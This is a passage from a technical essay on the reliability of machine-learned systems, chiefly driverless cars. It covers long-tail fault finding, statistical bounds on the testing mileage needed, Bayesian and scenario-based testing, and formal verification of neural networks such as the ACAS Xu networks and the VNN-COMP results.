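A learned system's remaining failures usually form a long tail: many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for a large share of the errors. A fault that occurs with probability *p* per trial takes an average of 1/*p* trials to find. Engineers tend to find the common faults first, so each new fault tends to take longer to find than the one before.

Butler and Finelli illustrate this with an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who ran six programs on a stream of inputs and repaired each fault as it appeared. One of the programs went through these stages:

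| Stage of repair | Failure probability per input | Average inputs until a failure | Improvement on the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.11 | 9 | 9.2 times |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 384 | 41 times |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 475 | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 850 | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 1,306 | 1.5 times |

Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure probability, which assumes that every repair cuts the probability by the same factor, in this case about 4.1. Each additional nine then takes about 1.6 repairs. If each repair is about as hard as the last, every nine takes about the same amount of work, which is Karpathy's rule. But each repair also makes the next fault take about 4.1 times as long to find, so the search time grows tenfold with every nine, which is Dolgov's rule. Both rules can be true of the same program because Karpathy's describes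 the work of repairing faults and Dolgov's describes the work of finding them.

If the program followed this line, it would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation-style target of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The other five programs would need between 9 and 58 repairs, and finding the last fault in each would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures may be optimistic, because between stages 3 and 6 the program improved only by a factor of 3.4, whereas the line implies a factor of about 70.

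Edward Adams of IBM found the same pattern in commercial software. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), he examined the faults that customers had encountered in nine of the company's products and estimated how long each would take to cause a failure on a single installation. About a third would each cause one failure in 5,000 years of running, and only about 2% would each cause a failure more often than once in 50 years. In a product with 1,000 faults in these proportions, the 20 most frequent would together cause at least 0.4 failures a year on each installation, while the 330 or so rarest would together cause about 0.07. Repairing one of the frequent faults would therefore prevent at least 100 times as many failures as repairing one of the rarest.

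Retraining a model is a less precise kind of repair than fixing a program that people wrote. Still, a long tail of situations can by itself produce the power laws that researchers measure in learned systems. If the *k*th most common kind of situation on the road has a share proportional to 1/*k*², then after *n* examples the training data will include most kinds that occur more often than once in *n*, which is roughly the first √*n*. The missing kinds make up about 1/√*n* of all driving. If the model fails on those and handles the rest, its error falls as *n*^(−0.5), and each added nine of reliability takes 100 times as much data. If the shares fall more slowly, as 1/*k*^1.5, the error falls as *n*^(−1/3) and each nine takes 1,000 times as much. This simplified calculation assumes that one example of each kind is enough, which is too generous to the model, and that the model can't generalise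 from one kind to another, which is too harsh.

### Ways to make a nine cheaper

These calculations assume that examples arrive at random, but developers can choose which ones to use. Ben Sorscher and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, showed in theory that with a good enough way of ranking examples, error can fall exponentially with the size of the selected dataset. Each nine would then take the same amount of work, as Karpathy described. In practice, however, they could discard only about 20% of ImageNet's training images without losing accuracy. With an exponent of 0.31, using the full dataset that efficiently would lower the error rate by about 7%, while a nine requires a 90% reduction. They also found it better to keep the hard examples when data was plentiful and the easy ones when it was scarce.

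Collecting data specifically from situations where the system is known to be weak can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If night rain makes up 2% of driving, a developer who wants 10,000 images of it has to collect 500,000 at random but only 10,000 by sending cars out on rainy nights. The saving grows as the situation gets rarer. Scale AI, summarising a talk by Dolgov, notes that more data from ordinary driving has limited value, while data from sparsely covered situations can drastically change how the system performs in them. Waymo has automated much of this collection. But a company can target only situations it knows about or can detect.

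A large fleet encounters situations that nobody anticipated. Waymo took about 15 years to drive its first 100 million fully autonomous miles and about seven months to drive the next 100 million, according to Buteau. A larger fleet encounters rare events sooner, but each event still takes the same number of miles to find on average, and those miles cost money.

Lowering the error rate also requires finding the events that matter. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated "Critic" that looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. Waymo says this is meant to stop the driving model from "grading its own homework". However, Dolgov told the podcast host John Collison in 2026 that the driver, the simulator and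 the critic all start from the same large model before Waymo specialises them. If that model has a blind spot, the critic may share it, and engineers would never see the cases it missed.

Simulation lets a company multiply the rare cases it has found. Buteau notes that Dolgov has written that Waymo took incidents in which a test driver had to intervene and generated hundreds or thousands of variations of each. The simulated traffic has to react to the driverless car. In a replay of recorded data, a car that cuts across three lanes will carry on whether or not the driverless car brakes, so the replay can't show how the encounter would have ended. Waymo therefore uses simulations in which other road users respond, and these can also create events that its cars haven't encountered. Producing a rare event then takes some computing time instead of millions of miles of driving. But simulation can't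 show how often such events happen in the real world or ensure that a simulated pedestrian behaves as a real one would, so a model can become very good at situations that occur only in the simulator.

Pretrained models make the first nines of reliability much easier to reach. A developer can take a model already trained on huge numbers of images and texts and train it further to output a path for the car. Dolgov told Collison that such a model drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions, which might be enough for a driver-assistance product, but that it is "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs. Patel suggested to Karpathy that newer models can do much of what took self-driving teams years without extra work, such as understanding that a person waving in the road wants the car to stop. Karpathy wasn't sure how much they can do without extra work and still saw many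 gaps.

In the power law, a better starting model mainly lowers *a*. If pretraining cuts *a* tenfold, the developer gains a nine at every dataset size, which would otherwise have taken 720 times as much data at an exponent of 0.35. This gain happens once, and unless the exponent changes too, the next nine still takes 720 times as much data. New methods can have similar effects. According to Buteau, Dolgov said in 2018 that Waymo and the research group Google Brain had used deep neural networks to cut pedestrian-detection errors 100-fold within months. If that is right, they gained two nines faster than Karpathy's team did, though on one component and probably from a low starting point.

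A company can also gain nines by narrowing what the system does. In the first section's example, night rain raised a detector's error rate from 0.05% to 0.64% in a wet winter. If the carmaker excludes night rain from the operational design domain, the rate returns to 0.05% without any new training, but the car can no longer do 30% of the driving. The car also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain, and it needs a safe way to stop if rain begins during a night journey. Driver-assistance systems also narrow the job by leaving rare cases to the human driver, so they need far fewer nines of their own.

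### When each claim holds

Adding a nine takes about as long as adding the previous one when the team spends most of its time repairing faults, and about ten times as long when it spends most of its time finding them. If each repair to Butler and Finelli's program takes a week, continuous testing at ten inputs a second covers about 6 million inputs in that time. As long as the program fails more often than once in 6 million inputs, faults turn up faster than the engineers can repair them, and each nine takes the same 1.6 weeks of repair work. Once failures become rarer than that, the engineers spend most of their time waiting for the next one. At one failure in a billion inputs, the wait averages more than three years, and it grows tenfold with each further nine.

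A team can therefore expect Karpathy's rule to hold until it clears its backlog of known failures, and Dolgov's to hold after that. More test cars or faster simulation delay the change, though the cost of running them still grows. Butler and Finelli add that someone has to decide whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For a learned system, this may mean paying people to label images, so searching for failures can become the main cost much earlier than in the example.

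The tenfold rule is too optimistic for a developer who only adds more random examples, because the exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured imply increases of hundreds of times or more. It is also too optimistic close to a floor, where the developer needs a better sensor or cleaner labels. Google's hundredfold steps probably arise because some nines require a different kind of system. A service with a 99.9% target can be down for 43 minutes a month, which may give an engineer time to wake up and repair it. A 99.99% target allows only about four minutes, so the company has to build and test machinery that lets the service recover by itself. The nine after such a step may cost comparatively little.

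Forecasts depend heavily on which rule is used. In The Technium, Kelly guesses that developing driverless cars that need almost no human support will take about as much work as Waymo has already done. The equal-work rule would give the same estimate if Waymo had already gained half of the nines it needs. Under the tenfold rule, one more nine would take nine times as much work as Waymo has done so far.

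## How much testing it takes to show a low failure rate

A developer who adds another nine of reliability also has to demonstrate it. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

### The failure-free bound

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and no trial affects the next. It then gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, which is approximately e^(−np) when *p* is small. Testers want a system that only just misses the requirement to have little chance of passing by luck. If they set that chance at α, they need

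e^(−np) ≤ α, and therefore n ≥ ln(1/α) / p.

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(20) is almost exactly 3, so the test takes about 3/*p* trials. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set a distance to drive. The standard covers hazards that arise when a car's sensors or algorithms can't cope with a situation even though nothing has broken.

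Testers who want to allow *k* failures use the probability of seeing at most *k*:

e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^k/k!) ≤ α, where λ = np.

For one failure at 95% confidence, λ has to be 4.74.

| Failure rate to show, per trial | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Failure-free time for one unit, if a trial is an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,740 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.74 million | 340 years |
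| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.74 billion | 340,000 years |

If one of 3,000 trials fails, the lowest failure rate the testers can claim is 4.74/3,000, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³. Another 1,740 trials without a failure would let them claim 10⁻³, but only if they had decided beforehand to allow one failure. Betschinske and colleagues point out that extending a test after a failure makes a bad system more likely to pass. In this example, the chance rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

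The 95% is how often the test rejects a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. Of 100 such systems, about five would pass. A system below the limit can also fail the test. One with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3/*p* trials without a failure, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance. A developer therefore needs a system with a failure rate far below the limit to be reasonably sure of passing.

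### Testing to aviation targets

Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would have to wait an average of 10¹⁰ hours to see a single failure of a system that meets their target, a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a 10-hour mission.

| Units on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours (1.14 million years) |
| 10 | 10⁹ hours (114,000 years) |
| 100 | 10⁸ hours (11,400 years) |
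| 10,000 | 10⁶ hours (114 years) |

A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. A failure-free test at 95% confidence would take three times as long, or about 340 years with 10,000 units. Butler and Finelli thought costs would rarely allow more than 10 units.

Testers can sometimes run software faster than real time, which helps if the system receives inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, 32 years for one input an hour and 1.14 million years for ten inputs a second. Flight controls are at the fast end of this range, and a model that reads scans is closer to the slow end. The model could process in an afternoon the 3,000 scans needed to show a failure rate of 10⁻³ per scan, but establishing the correct diagnosis for each scan would take much longer.

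Engineers use reliability growth models to reduce the testing by extrapolation. They record how long a program runs between failures as they repair it, then fit a curve to the record to predict the latest version's failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted a line of this kind to Nagel and Skrivan's data, and it implied tens of thousands of years of testing or more. In an easier case that Butler and Finelli considered, with one input a minute and testing 1,000 times faster than real time, finding the last fault would still take between 19 and 66 years, depending on the program. Even then, the engineers would have to trust that the curve holds far beyond their data.

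*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fits reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when a human driver took over from the software. A longer study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), recommends using such models' predictions to plan a test programme but not to decide whether a car is safe.

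Littlewood and Strigini reached a result parallel to Butler and Finelli's by a different route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone should expect after watching a system run for *t* hours without a failure. If that person began by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the probability of another *s* hours without a failure is

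t / (t + s).

When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half. An observer who wants even odds that a system will run for 10⁹ hours without failing must therefore first watch it run for 10⁹ hours without failing. The probability is higher when *s* is smaller than *t*. After 10 million miles without a crash, the chance of another million without one is about 91%.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

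In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied similar statistics to driverless cars. They used the 2013 US rates for human drivers, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The years in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
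|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The size of the rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

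The top row is the failure-free bound. For the bottom row, let λ₀ be the human rate and λ₁ the car's true rate. The distance needed is

n = λ₁ ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance that a car which really is 20% better will pass. With only a 50% chance of passing, z₂ is zero and the distance for deaths falls from 11 billion to 5 billion miles. The difference between the two rates is squared, so small improvements are extremely hard to detect. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 5% improvement in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

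By the same formula, showing a 10% improvement, the safety level in Kalra and Groves's early-release scenario, takes about 51 billion miles. A test fleet could never drive that far, but if such cars drove 5% of American miles, they would do so in under four months. The best evidence that early release was justified would therefore be available only after a very large release.

Driving the 275 million miles is now feasible for a commercial fleet. Waymo's cars drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in three cities in 2024, according to company figures reported by IIHS, a US road-safety institute. A company could also accept a lower confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50% for components. Using that level here would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, but a car with exactly the same death rate as human drivers would then pass half the time.

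Counting crashes takes far less driving than counting deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, an email to a system-safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed using crashes because seat belts and airbags will still stop many of them from becoming fatal. He read a distance of about 1 million miles from RAND's graph, somewhat below the 1.6 million in its table. But the car must have no reported crashes in that distance, and a car that crashed as often as human drivers would have about three. Google's test fleet had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, four of them serious enough to report. Thomas (2016) replied that the comparison holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

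### What the calculations assume about the system

All of these calculations depend on Thomas's condition, because a failure rate applies only to a system in a particular use. Suppose a car drives 3 million miles without a crash, 1% of them on snow. The company can claim a crash rate below 10⁻⁶ per mile for that mixture of roads and weather. But the car has driven only 30,000 miles on snow, which supports a claim of only 10⁻⁴ per mile there. If the company moves its cars to a city where it snows all winter, most of its evidence will come from conditions the cars now meet less often.

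The trials also have to be independent. Three million camera images, taken at ten a second, make 83 hours of video. If the images come in groups of 100 so similar that a model gets all of them right or all of them wrong, the test has only 30,000 independent trials. A test with no errors then supports an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ on the error rate per image, a hundred times higher than if every image were independent.

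The system must also stay the same during the test, but developers retrain learned systems as they collect data. Zhao and colleagues describe a possible defence of assuming a constant failure rate. A car may have a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that brings it to a stop. If that system prevents most of the accidents that the learned part would cause, the car's overall failure rate might stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They add that retraining may change which failures the safety system has to handle, so the company would have to justify this approximation.

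Finally, testers have to know whether each trial failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a car's planned path. If the monitor lets the car proceed, the next few seconds usually show whether that was right. If it brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation. In their example, an operator checks 50,000 decisions and finds two false alarms and two misses. A less detailed log might record only the total, four failures. Salako and Muhammad found that using such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

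### Starting with some confidence

Assessors usually know something about a car before they test it on the road, from its design, from simulation and from the record of similar products. Bayesian statistics lets them use this knowledge. They start with a prior, which states how likely they consider each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. But few people can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape.

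In conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Zhao and their colleagues have developed, the assessor needs to state only a few beliefs, which they can defend. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues work through a case with RAND's human death rate, *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The developer's goal is a car 100 times safer, with a rate ε of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Before road testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the car meets this goal. In the least favourable prior, the car either only just meets the goal, with probability θ, or is slightly worse than a human driver, with probability 1 − θ. After *n* miles without a death, confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

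c = θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)),

and therefore

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

With a prior confidence θ of 90% and *c* at 95%, the logarithm is ln(19/9), or 0.75, and *n* is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If θ is 50%, *n* is 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure, and if θ is 10%, *n* is 476 million. If θ is 95%, no driving is necessary, because the assessor was already confident enough.

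The advantage of a strong prior disappears if somebody dies during testing. The right-hand column of the next table applies Zhao and colleagues' formula for tests with failures to the same claim, using their assumption that no car could do better than 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile.

| Method | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical bound | 275 million | 435 million |
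| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

The assessor believed that the car was probably at least 100 times safer than a human driver, which allows for the possibility that it is almost perfect. A death would be nearly impossible with an almost perfect car, so a single death shifts most of the probability to the car being worse than a human driver. The result depends strongly on the lowest death rate assumed to be possible. If that rate were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the 1.6 billion miles would fall to about 920 million.

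Assessors still have to justify their prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% might be reasonable if a car's learned components are backed up by simple, conventional safety systems that engineers can verify thoroughly. That figure would be much harder to defend for a car that relies on a single trained model. However far the car drives, the prior beliefs in this example can't support a claim that its failure rate is lower than the developer's goal. The method can be adapted to trials that aren't independent, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives bounds for that case.

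### Keeping credit after an update

Suppose version A of the car drives 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough for the claim at 90% prior confidence. The company then releases version B. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far version B has to drive before the assessor can make the same claim for it:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | New miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
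| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take four and a half months to drive 19 million miles. A company that releases updates monthly could not finish testing each one before releasing the next unless it was almost certain about each one. The 170 million miles for 80% confidence are more than version A originally needed, because the assessor began with 90% confidence that version A met the goal but has no such starting confidence in version B. If the assessor can separately justify 90% confidence that version B meets the goal, starting again would take only 69 million miles.

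Retraining can add new mistakes while it corrects old ones, so a lower average error rate on the old tests is not enough to give a developer 99% confidence in an update.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car that stays the same while its surroundings change. In the paper's example, a car has driven in winter, when 14% of situations are difficult, and will now drive in summer, when 9% are. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter situations without a failure then replace only about 120 in summer, and the benefit levels off as the car drives more in winter. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

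Salako and Muhammad describe a related proposal by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. A company starts with a small deployment and calculates a conservative probability that the cars will get through a limited future period without a failure. If they do, the evidence supports a larger deployment or a longer period. This method resembles Littlewood and Strigini's formula over short distances. Starting small limits the number of people exposed while evidence is scarce, but those people are still exposed to cars whose long-term failure rate nobody has shown.

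### Counting more frequent events

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing road testing, each of which replaces some of the missing data with an assumption. They rated each method using their own judgement, found important gaps or weaknesses in all ten, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Continental, a car-parts maker, funded the work.

Bishop's proposal to count crashes instead of deaths assumes that a driverless car's crashes are as likely to kill as a human driver's. In RAND's figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A driverless car might avoid nearly all minor crashes, and so have half as many crashes overall, but still have as many deaths. Near misses are even more frequent than crashes, but using them requires a similar assumption about the ratio of near misses to crashes.

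Betschinske and colleagues describe how this works for automatic emergency braking, which can cause a crash by braking for no reason. The software brakes wrongly only after it wrongly predicts a collision, and most such predictions don't lead to braking. Suppose the limit is one false braking per million kilometres and at most one in 100 false predictions leads to braking. The developer then only has to show that false predictions occur less than once per 10,000 kilometres, which takes 30,000 kilometres of driving instead of 3 million. But the developer also has to show that the proportion is at most one in 100. That takes about 300 false predictions without a braking, which would take 3 million kilometres to collect at one per 10,000 kilometres. The developer therefore saves no driving unless it can estimate the proportion from other data, such as recordings from older cars, and those recordings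 must produce the same kinds of false prediction as the new car's sensors would.

### Choosing the test situations

Most miles are uneventful, so developers often create dangerous situations on purpose. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, showed that this does not always find faults faster than ordinary driving. Suppose a developer divides driving into 100 kinds of situation and runs 100 tests of each, or 10,000 in all. The alternative is to take 10,000 situations at random from real traffic. If the car has a single fault, which appears in only one kind of situation, the chance of finding it depends on how common that kind is:

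| Share of real situations | Failures when the situation arises | Chance of finding the fault with chosen tests | Chance with random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 86% |

Passing every test on a list of chosen situations also doesn't show how often a car will crash in use. To estimate that, testers multiply the failure rate in each kind of situation by how often the situation occurs, and add up the results. Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual tests. Testers make dangerous events more frequent, then reduce the weight of each result by the same factor.

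Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 miles. To show that these cut-ins cause fewer than one crash in 100 million miles, a company could drive about 300 million miles without such a crash. It could also stage 3,000 dangerous cut-ins without a crash, to show that fewer than one in 1,000 ends in one. If a staged cut-in takes as long as a mile of driving, the second method is 100,000 times faster. Feng and colleagues reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash, and corrected for how rarely real drivers would do so. They tested a real car on a track with this simulated traffic around it.

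These methods assume that testers know how often each situation arises. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as testers believe, the crash rate from them is twice the estimate. A situation missing from their traffic model adds nothing to the estimate, even if it could kill many people.

### Checking a simulator against the road

Companies run most such tests in simulation and assume that the simulated car fails as often as the real one would. Zhao and colleagues propose testing this assumption by comparing the two failure rates. In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 situations on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants to be 95% sure that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results justify only 83% confidence. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 situations (2.9%),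 which meets the 95% requirement.

The comparison works because near misses are common in the example. If the car has no fatal crashes in 500 real situations and none in simulation, the two results agree, but 500 situations without a failure show only that the real rate is below 0.6%. The simulator could be wrong by up to that much and still pass. The two rates can also match when the simulated and real cars fail in different situations. Zhao and colleagues therefore want independent evidence that the simulator's physical models are accurate, and further comparisons after release.

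### Extrapolating from close calls

Extreme value analysis uses the most dangerous events on record to estimate the frequency of worse ones that haven't happened yet. An engineer who has observed no collisions could still estimate their rate by recording how many seconds remained before impact each time a car came close to one. If that margin falls below one second once in 1,000 miles and below half a second once in 10,000, each half-second less makes the event ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the margin will reach zero, meaning a collision, once in 100,000 miles.

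The method assumes that collisions are an extreme form of the close calls in the data. This is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but much less plausible for a learned system that brakes promptly for every pedestrian it detects and occasionally fails to detect one. That car may stop well short of pedestrians for years before it hits one at full speed, and its earlier close calls would not indicate how often that will happen. Betschinske and colleagues rate the method's validity from poor to good, depending on how engineers apply it.

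## Proving properties of a trained network

A detector that has found every pedestrian in a million test images may still miss the next one. For some properties of a trained network, engineers can replace testing with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated region, tested or not. This is possible because the weights stay fixed after training, so the network is a long formula.

### Bounding the output

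To verify a network *f*, engineers choose a set of inputs *X* and a condition *P* on the output, and try to show that

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P.

To disprove a claim that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a set *X*, verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output breaks the condition. The set is usually a box, in which each input variable lies between a lower and an upper limit, and it contains far too many points to try one by one.

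Many networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). As a small example, suppose *x* is a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, negative on the left, and *y* is the size of the steering correction in degrees. A network with two neurons computes

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

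The engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 while *x* is between −1 and 1. They use interval bound propagation, which works out the limits of each neuron in turn. Since *x* and −*x* are both at most 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, which isn't enough to prove the claim.

The claim is still true, because *y* is the absolute value of *x* and never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the method treats the two neurons as independent. For *y* to reach 2, the car would have to be a metre to the right and a metre to the left at the same time.

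Splitting the problem into cases removes the looseness. If *x* is between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero, and if *x* is between −1 and 0, h₁ is zero. In both cases *y* is at most 1, and the two cases cover the whole region, so the proof is finished. However, each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line (z + 1)/2. So h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the engineers add these bounds, *x* cancels and they get y ≤ 1 without splitting. The leading verifiers use linear bounds like these and split where the bounds are still too loose.

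A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, though the time needed can be impractically long. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete, because its bounds can be too loose to settle the question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of the French verifier PyRAT, whose developers say it is complete for ReLU networks.

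### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known early success concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they feared was too large for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both aircraft's speeds. It scored five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

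Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that these simulations could not rule out faulty advice between the tested points. They extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU neurons. Their program, Reluplex, first adjusts values to try to satisfy all the constraints, and splits a neuron into on and off cases only after repeated adjustments fail. After it had split about 10% of the neurons, the tighter bounds often made it unnecessary to split the rest. Previous tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

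| Property | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
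| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | – |

The second property failed because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The verifier had worked correctly, but the engineers had specified the wrong property, and a proof cannot prevent that mistake.

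### What verifiers can do now

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track, with networks ranging from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, solved 94% of the problems, followed by Vibecheck with 92%, PyRAT with 79% and NeuralSAT with 78%. A deliberately simple, incomplete verifier that never splits cases solved 46%.

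α,β-CROWN has now won six years in a row, the first four of which Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, describes. Vibecheck is new, and its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

Solving a problem can mean disproving the claim. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 claims and found counterexamples to another 1,182. Its results on some of the problem sets show how much the difficulty varies:

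| Task | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone's controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, large older network (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

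Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each problem, so each tool took less than six hours for the whole set. In 2017, checking part of one property took 110 hours, but the newer tools also had powerful graphics processors.

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour unchanged. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but use operations that are harder to bound. A tool called ACT reported all 200 transformer problems as proved, but the designers of that set had removed nearly all the false claims they could find, so a faulty verifier that always answered "proved" could get the same score. The 94% also depends on which problems people submit. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 problem sets, though it removed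 easy cases from several.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, a wrong answer lost 15 times as many points as a right answer earned, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so a proof may not hold in practice if an output is extremely close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

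### "No pedestrian is missed"

The harder problem is specifying what the network should do. To prove that a detector never misses a pedestrian, an engineer would have to define *X* as the set of all images that contain one. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of 3 million numbers. Nobody has a formula that identifies which of these lists show a person, and such a formula could itself be used as the detector.

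Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness. They take an image that a person has labelled and show that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network is right and a verifier can prove that it stays right. In preparing one problem set for the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained networks specifically to make such proofs easier and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each:

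| Test images | Change allowed per pixel, in brightness levels out of 255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
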